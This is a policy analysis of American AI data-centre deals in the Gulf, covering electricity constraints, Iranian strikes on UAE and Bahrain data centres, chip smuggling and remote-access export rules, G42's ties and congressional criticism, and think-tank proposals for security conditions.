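The average American project may be fast enough today, but a shortage of electricity could slow the next ones. Fist and Datta expected companies to look abroad because of a forecast in their 2024 report for the Institute for Progress. They projected that AI data centres worldwide would need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW, much of it unsuitable for data centres. Their estimates of new AI demand ranged from 60% to 330% of American growth.

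The demand in that forecast still looks reasonable. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. American electricity supply has grown faster than Fist and Datta expected. The country added nearly 40 GW of solar capacity in 2024, which at typical output averages about 10 GW over the year, twice the 5 GW of annual growth they forecast. But solar panels produce nothing at night, so a data centre that relies on them needs large batteries, and homes, factories and electric cars compete for the same power.

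Connecting new power plants to the American grid is slow. Those that joined in 2023 had waited five years on average, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years, and sometimes five, to arrive. Texas connects new plants faster, in two to three years, because its grid operator lets them start before it has finished strengthening the lines and cuts their output when the lines are full.

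Many developers have stopped waiting for grid power and turned to behind-the-meter power, which they generate at the data centre. Developers expect to use it at about 30% of planned American data centres. It can save a year or more, and regulators can be quick. Texas approved ten gas turbines for Abilene within two weeks of the application. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that without this option, American timelines would look more like those in Germany, where a project takes 42 months.

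But on-site power costs more than grid power in most places, and turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, is sold out through 2028, and large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive. Much of the 250 GW of gas capacity that Dubach counted in the American pipeline will have to wait for them. On-site plants also work better for sites of a few hundred megawatts than for the multi-gigawatt clusters that developers are planning.

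Data centres could also make better use of the existing grid. Grids are built to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres cut their grid use 1% of the time, existing grids in the United States and the European Union could support about 110 GW of them. Operators could run on batteries during those hours or move work elsewhere. Google has already agreed to reduce demand at peak times under contracts covering 1 GW.

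Local opposition may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. By the summer, 54% told the Pew Research Center that data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which reports both polls, lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped, and 96 large sites in operation or under construction. The list is hand-picked, so the number of disputes is surely higher.

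Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, among other states, have proposed bills to block new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest of these efforts will probably fail. Developers have so far been able to move to friendlier states, but moving gets harder as opposition spreads to places that used to welcome them. In the model, a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

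The Gulf could relieve only a small part of an American power shortage. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against about 4,300 in the United States. A hundred gigawatts of AI data centres running around the clock would use about 880 terawatt-hours a year, more than the whole region produces. The 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44. That is 1% of American generation, but about a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). With Humain's 6 GW, the two countries' plans come to about 12% of the Gulf's output. The Gulf states can build new power plants, but they too will need turbines. The UAE could also face power cuts if planners do not strengthen the grid in time, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper.

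### What the war with Iran changed

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

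Iran has also treated data centres as targets in their own right. Its state news agency claimed the military had aimed at the data centre in Bahrain because of the site's alleged role in supporting American forces. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

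The UAE is now revising its plans, six people told Reuters. The project will probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground halls, with the most sensitive data stored inside mountains. The first phase is expected to continue with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

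Spreading out the sites makes it harder for one attack to disable everything, but it gives up some advantages of a single campus. A single campus needs one large power connection and one security perimeter, and it lets an operator link all the chips closely for training. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would add to the cost or the schedule.

Insurance has become a serious expense in the Gulf. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude war, and by one estimate, $100 million of war cover there cost $5 million after the fighting began, 19 times the earlier price. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover. The head of the American power company Constellation Energy asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

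Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two versions of the war's effect, both of which erase the UAE's advantage:

- In a short war, projects take six months longer, construction other than computing equipment costs 10% more, and war insurance costs 0.5% of capital spending a year. The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States.
- In a long war, the delay is a year, construction costs rise 20% and insurance costs 1% a year. The UAE falls 7.8% behind, to sixth place.

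Delay accounts for about half of the loss in each case, based on the model's cost of a year's delay in the United States. The insurance assumptions look low next to the quoted premium of 5%. A 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, so a 1% premium would be $38 million a year and a 5% premium would be $190 million. Prices may have fallen since, and a company as large as Amazon or Microsoft can choose to carry some of the risk itself, which would save premiums but leave it to bear that part of the loss if a missile hit.

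Investors are still interested in the Gulf. OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making good progress with the UAE, and in November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Funds from the region were also reportedly in talks to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. But that money would go to an American company, which could spend it on chips in Texas. Orders for the eight further buildings at Stargate UAE would be better evidence that American companies still want to put their own hardware there.

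## Would American compute in the Gulf help the United States or China?

The Trump administration has defended the Gulf deals mainly as a way to compete with China. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI when Trump announced the deals, argued in 2025 that refusing to sell American chips to friendly countries would push them towards Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. He wanted as much of the world as possible to depend on American chips, cloud services and models.

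When the presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. A few weeks later, he told senators that allies could buy AI chips if approved American operators ran both the data centre and the cloud. The July 2026 rule departs from that condition by letting G42 buy chips for itself without a licence. The demand that G42 become a US company by April may be an attempt to meet the condition after the fact.

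OpenAI launched its "OpenAI for Countries" programme two weeks before it announced Stargate UAE. The programme offers to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT for their citizens, and asks them to invest in OpenAI's American sites in return. OpenAI presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI" and give countries an alternative to authoritarian versions. Its first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties, so any democratic element of the partnership has to come from OpenAI's models and terms of use.

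Nvidia bases its argument on market share. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and he called the export controls a failure. Programmers write software for the chips they have, so a country that starts on Huawei's chips is likely to stay with them. This effect is real, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in pointing it out.

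### Could Huawei have supplied the Gulf?

Huawei did not have enough chips to replace Nvidia in the Gulf in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Huawei's best chip at the time was about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so its whole output would have equalled about 160,000 H100s. That is roughly the compute that Commerce licensed to G42 and Humain together that November. Huawei would have needed about five years of its total production to fill the 1 GW Stargate UAE.

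Kessler's figure may have been too low. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about four times that, partly because Huawei had stockpiled parts made in Taiwan. Even that many chips would not have filled Stargate UAE, and Chinese AI companies wanted the chips too. These companies would hardly smuggle Nvidia chips or rent them abroad if Huawei could meet their needs.

China's position in the Gulf is stronger in other technology. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres, telecom networks or other digital systems there over nearly a decade, and much of that equipment is still running, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). The article adds that chip sales may do little to counter cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Those models run on Nvidia hardware, so a Gulf company could buy an entirely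 American data centre and run them there.

The shortage of Huawei chips also meant that Washington could have asked for more in return for American chips, because a Gulf state that wanted a gigawatt of AI compute in 2025 had no other supplier. Just Security warned that year that in a dispute over control, the Gulf states could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. The threat to go back to Chinese suppliers will be more credible if Huawei's production grows.

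### Smuggled chips

China could benefit from Gulf data centres if someone moved the chips to China or if Chinese companies used them over the internet. Sacks dismissed the first danger in June 2025, saying that AI servers came in eight-foot, two-ton racks that were easy to check. Huang had made the same point a month earlier and said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

Inspectors would probably notice if chips went missing from a large, monitored site. One of Nvidia's Blackwell racks holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, so the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department licensed for G42 would fill fewer than 500 racks. Inspectors could count those in a day and compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's records. If someone removed ten racks, the site's power use would drop by more than a megawatt.

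Smugglers have mostly worked through resellers instead. They buy smaller servers, typically with eight chips each, through a shell company in a country with looser controls, then resell them. After two or three sales, the manufacturer may not know where the servers are.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy servers to fool inspectors, which suggests that inspectors should check that servers are running as well as count them.

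The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from court cases, press reports and advertisements by Chinese sellers.

None of these cases involved chips taken from a Gulf data centre. But the UAE is a trading hub, and a source told Reuters in January 2025 that organised smuggling had passed through it, as well as through Malaysia and Singapore. The data centres' clean record is weak evidence so far, because few advanced chips had reached them. In November 2026, BIS named five countries with a high risk of diversion, none of them in the Gulf: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

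Huang changed his account on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

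Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The testimony discredits the general assurance of 2025, but it does not show that anyone could remove large numbers of chips unnoticed from a guarded campus in Abu Dhabi.

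### Rented chips

Remote access is harder to detect because the chips stay where inspectors expect them to be. It was also legal for years. Since 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, a rule that BIS restated in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). But the company could rent the same chips, because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese firms took advantage of this in Southeast Asia by using shell companies to rent leading American chips from cloud providers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank.

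In the Gulf, export licences set the limits on Chinese customers, so the July 2026 exemptions removed those limits for G42 and the other listed companies in the UAE, as Just Security pointed out. The July rule requires every end user to be on the exempt list, but under BIS's old interpretation, a customer who only rented computing time probably did not count as an end user.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap four months later. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre "wherever located" if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips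 arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners or operators that already had such customers must get one by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies.

The new rule also covers G42 and the American companies in the UAE. They are exempt from the licence requirement for shipping chips to the country, but the new rule restricts what the chips are used for. It is in Part 744 of the export regulations, which they must still obey.

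The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the Diffusion Rule used for its caps. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 1 MW of computing, which is half a percent of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. A Chinese customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting its rentals among connected sites, because the threshold applies to the combined total of "linked data centers" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

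For the largest Chinese customers, then, the November rule restores a limit in the UAE. But it does not restore everything that a licence could require:

- It depends on what the operator knows. The legal definition of "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and BIS expects operators to check who owns their customers, but a well-hidden shell company could still get through.
- It does not apply to the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. An operator would have to make sure that a customer who rented chips for that purpose did not train models on them.
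- BIS will consider applications case by case, so it could allow some Chinese companies to rent large amounts.
- It does not by itself bring back the security and reporting conditions in G42's earlier licence, which gave American officials a way to see what was happening at the site.

The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026), by Elizabeth Dent, calls the November rules the most serious effort so far to close these loopholes but finds the Gulf still exposed. Dent worries that contractors, cloud customers, and Chinese hardware or software connected to American systems could give Beijing access through a trusted partner, even without the partner's knowledge. A rule about selling compute to Chinese companies would not cover a maintenance contractor who copied data. Dent thinks Saudi Arabia presents a similar problem because it keeps working with both American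 and Chinese technology companies.

The UAE and Qatar joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains in mid-November, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). The declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies are sensitive and proposes five working groups, but these steps fall well short of letting American inspectors into data centres.

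### G42 and its critics in Congress

G42 has drawn more scrutiny than any other Gulf company. In a January 2024 letter, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. He cited its dealings with Huawei and the genetics company BGI, and said that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was connected to a network of companies that supported China's military. G42 denied the allegations.

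By then the company had begun to cut its Chinese ties. Xiao said in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and in February 2024 the company said it had sold its investments in China, including a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Removing Chinese equipment was also a condition of Microsoft's investment that April, according to CFR. But Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, reportedly took over G42's China-focused fund. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, oversees both companies, so the sale separated the businesses more than it changed who was in control. Dent's test is whether outsiders can verify G42's operations, ownership and partnerships, regardless of what the company promises.

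The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported that members of both parties feared the 2025 deals would give China a "backdoor" to American chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who succeeded Gallagher as chair, recalled the committee's warnings about G42 and wanted safeguards in place before any more agreements. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the deals could be dangerous because nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from China. The administration replied that the UAE had promised to prevent diversion and that American companies would run most of the compute.

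Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, has objected to the Trump family's financial ties to the same Emirati companies. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto firm. Each unit of USD1 is meant to be worth a dollar, and World Liberty can invest the dollars that back it. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the currency.

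Warren also says that Sheikh Tahnoon secretly bought 49% of World Liberty and that Trump made $263 million from the deal. According to Just Security, the sheikh paid half a billion dollars for the stake, and G42 received its first chip licences afterwards. In July 2026, Commerce exempted G42 from licensing and promised to review MGX's applications favourably. Warren called the rule corrupt and demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify.

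Trump said in February that he knew nothing about the sheikh's purchase and that his sons handled the business. CNBC's report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found no evidence in the rule that the dealings had influenced it, though such evidence would be unlikely to appear in a regulation. The sequence of events gives Congress a reason to investigate but does not prove a quid pro quo. The administration had other motives, including arms sales, investment and, according to the Commerce Department, the UAE's help against Iran.

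Congress is considering two bills that would add chip controls and affect the Gulf differently. The AI Overwatch Act, introduced by Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, would let Congress block chip sales to China and other adversaries, but would not directly affect sales to the UAE. The Chip Security Act, from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. A chip could confirm its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Location checks would make it much easier to catch smuggling from a Gulf site or anywhere else, but they would not reveal who was renting the chips.

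### The conditions that think tanks would set

Few of the think tanks that have studied the deals reject them outright. They disagree mostly about what Washington should demand and how much compute it should let the Gulf have.

SemiAnalysis gave one of the most favourable assessments, judging in May 2025 that the deals were good for the United States because they brought in Gulf money, gave American companies access to more electricity and tied the region to American technology. The electricity argument has weakened since the Iranian strikes, and Gulf money can also pay for data centres outside the Gulf.

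The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University agrees in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that the partnerships favour American over Chinese technology in the Gulf, and sees them as a chance to build transparency, security and other safeguards into the region's AI infrastructure. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) likewise ties American influence to the safeguards attached to the investment. On this view, Washington gave up part of the benefit when it let G42 buy chips without a licence.

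The New Lines Institute (2026) also favours cooperation with the UAE, provided that a tiered chip security framework guards against diversion. CNAS has supported exporting American AI infrastructure to partners under security conditions, and in its smuggling study it recommended location checks on chips and more money for enforcement. The American Security Project wants BIS to spell out the security and reporting requirements for Emirati and Saudi companies, and wants Congress to raise the bureau's yearly budget from $171 million to about $303 million. These proposals would cost little compared with a campus worth tens of billions of dollars, and the UAE would have had good reason to accept them while it was still waiting for its chips.

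Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment want the United States to limit its reliance on the Gulf and build more of its overseas compute with allied democracies. Security conditions can make diversion and remote access less likely, but they cannot change who governs the host country. An ally with independent courts is less likely to seize a data centre or help China use it. Two of the three also co-wrote Just Security's article criticising the July rule, so the two publications are not independent.

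Allied sites need not cost much more, since the Carnegie Endowment's model put costs in Finland and Canada close to those in the United States. But few allies could spare 5 GW of power for one campus, so developers would have to spread their sites over several countries. That suits inference better than a single large training run.
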